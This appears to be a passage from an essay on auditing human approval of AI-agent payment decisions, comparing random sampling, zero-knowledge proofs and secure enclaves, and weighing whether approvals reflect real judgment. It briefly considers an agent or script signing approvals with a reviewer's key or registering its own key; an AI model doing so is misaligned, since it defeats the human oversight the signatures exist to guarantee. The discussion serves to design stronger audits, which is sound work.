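The simplest alternative to a zero-knowledge proof is to have an auditor sign a confidentiality agreement and read the cases. Suppose 3,960 payments needed a review last month and 5% of them have no valid approval. An auditor who opens 59 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of these. The auditor can also assess the quality of the reviews in the same 59 cases by reading the evidence packets and asking reviewers what they did.

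Sampling is unlikely to find a single missing review. If the only payment without an approval is the one for 48,000 euros, a random sample of 59 cases will include it about 1.5% of the time, whereas a zero-knowledge proof covers every entry. The proof also suits a company with hundreds of customers who all want assurance, since the company can't let each of them read the log.

Selective disclosure reveals some fields of a record and hides the rest. An insurer could show when a reviewer opened and decided each claim but hide the patient's name and illness. But a few harmless-looking fields may together identify someone. Zhou built two versions of a system for checking agents' credentials and conduct. One uses ordinary signatures and hashes and takes 97 microseconds to check. The other adds selective disclosure and zero-knowledge proofs and takes 13.8 milliseconds, which is about 140 times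 as long but still too short for an auditor to notice.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes secure hardware for auditing AI assessments of confidential funding applications. It describes zero-knowledge proofs as too computationally demanding for the large language models involved. The paying company could similarly run an agreed audit program in a secure enclave. The program would read the whole log, apply the escalation rules and output a signed yes or no. The enclave could also run a risk model at close to normal speed, so it is more practical than a zero-knowledge proof when a language model sets the scores. But the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken the protections of several such chips.

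*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) argues against using zero-knowledge proofs for personal agents because they are too slow for an agent that must answer within a second, need expensive hardware, and can show that a model ran correctly but not that its answer is true. The speed objection does not apply to a daily audit. The third objection is strong against proofs of a model's output. It is weaker against the payment statement, which claims only that certain signatures exist, but it applies again if someone treats those signatures as proof of good decisions.

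For most companies, an auditor with a random sample and a complete log is probably the best place to start. Zero-knowledge proofs are worthwhile when nobody outside the company may read even a sample, or when one missing review could do serious harm.

### Was the signer a person?

The payment statement requires a signature by a listed key, but a program with access to the key could also produce one. An ordinary signed receipt has the same weakness because, as Schrock acknowledges, the link between a key and a person depends on whoever keeps the register of keys. The zero-knowledge proof also hides which key signed which payment, so an outsider can't tell which reviewer to ask about a payment.

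The company can make it harder for software to sign. It can check each reviewer's identity in person before adding their key to the list, and use passkeys that require a fingerprint for every signature. The device's maker can certify that a key has this requirement, and the proof could require a certificate for every key on the list. These measures would stop an agent from registering its own key, but a reviewer could still sign 300 times without looking at the screen.

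The company could also prove that no key signed more than 60 approvals in a day, which is the most a reviewer can do in 420 working minutes at 7 minutes per careful review. This would expose one person or script signing everything. The company could get around the limit by registering employees who never review anything and using their keys, so the auditor should compare the list of registered reviewers with the staff who do the job.

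Hiding reviewers' names prevents a customer or regulator from singling out an employee. The EU has a similar aim for its digital identity wallet. Gopalakrishna notes that the law that created the wallet directs member states to integrate technologies such as zero-knowledge proofs, so that people can prove a fact about themselves without revealing the data behind it. A reviewer might one day use a wallet to prove that they are a qualified physician without giving their name, but this wouldn't show that they had applied their expertise to a particular case.

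### Proving the procedure instead of improving it

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that organisations under audit reshape their work around what auditors can check. Zero-knowledge proofs could encourage this, because they can establish with near certainty that approvals exist but not whether they are of good quality. As Fatonie and colleagues write, "Zero knowledge proves execution, not judgment". A company with a limited budget might spend it on obtaining approvals, which it can prove, rather than on improving their quality.

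A complete log can give false reassurance, and a zero-knowledge proof increases that risk because outsiders cannot see the cases. A proof that Cigna's doctors had signed every refusal would have been valid, but no journalist or auditor could have used it to find out how little time the doctors spent on them.

In addition to proving that signatures exist, a company could answer part of the objection by proving how its reviewers performed on planted cases. The auditor would write, for example, 200 forged payments, and the company would prove that its reviewers stopped at least 140 of them, without revealing any real payment or any reviewer's score. Gopalakrishna points out that judgments such as whether a message suits a client cannot be expressed as arithmetic, but a count of caught forgeries can. The company could also prove that a minimum time passed between opening and deciding each case,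 but this is weaker evidence because reviewers could meet it by waiting.

Even that proof would be of little use to a patient whose claim the insurer refused, because it would describe the reviews as a whole and the patient needs to know what happened in their own. Patients are already entitled to know their own diagnoses, so confidentiality gives the insurer little reason not to tell them what evidence the doctor saw, how long the doctor took and why the claim was refused.
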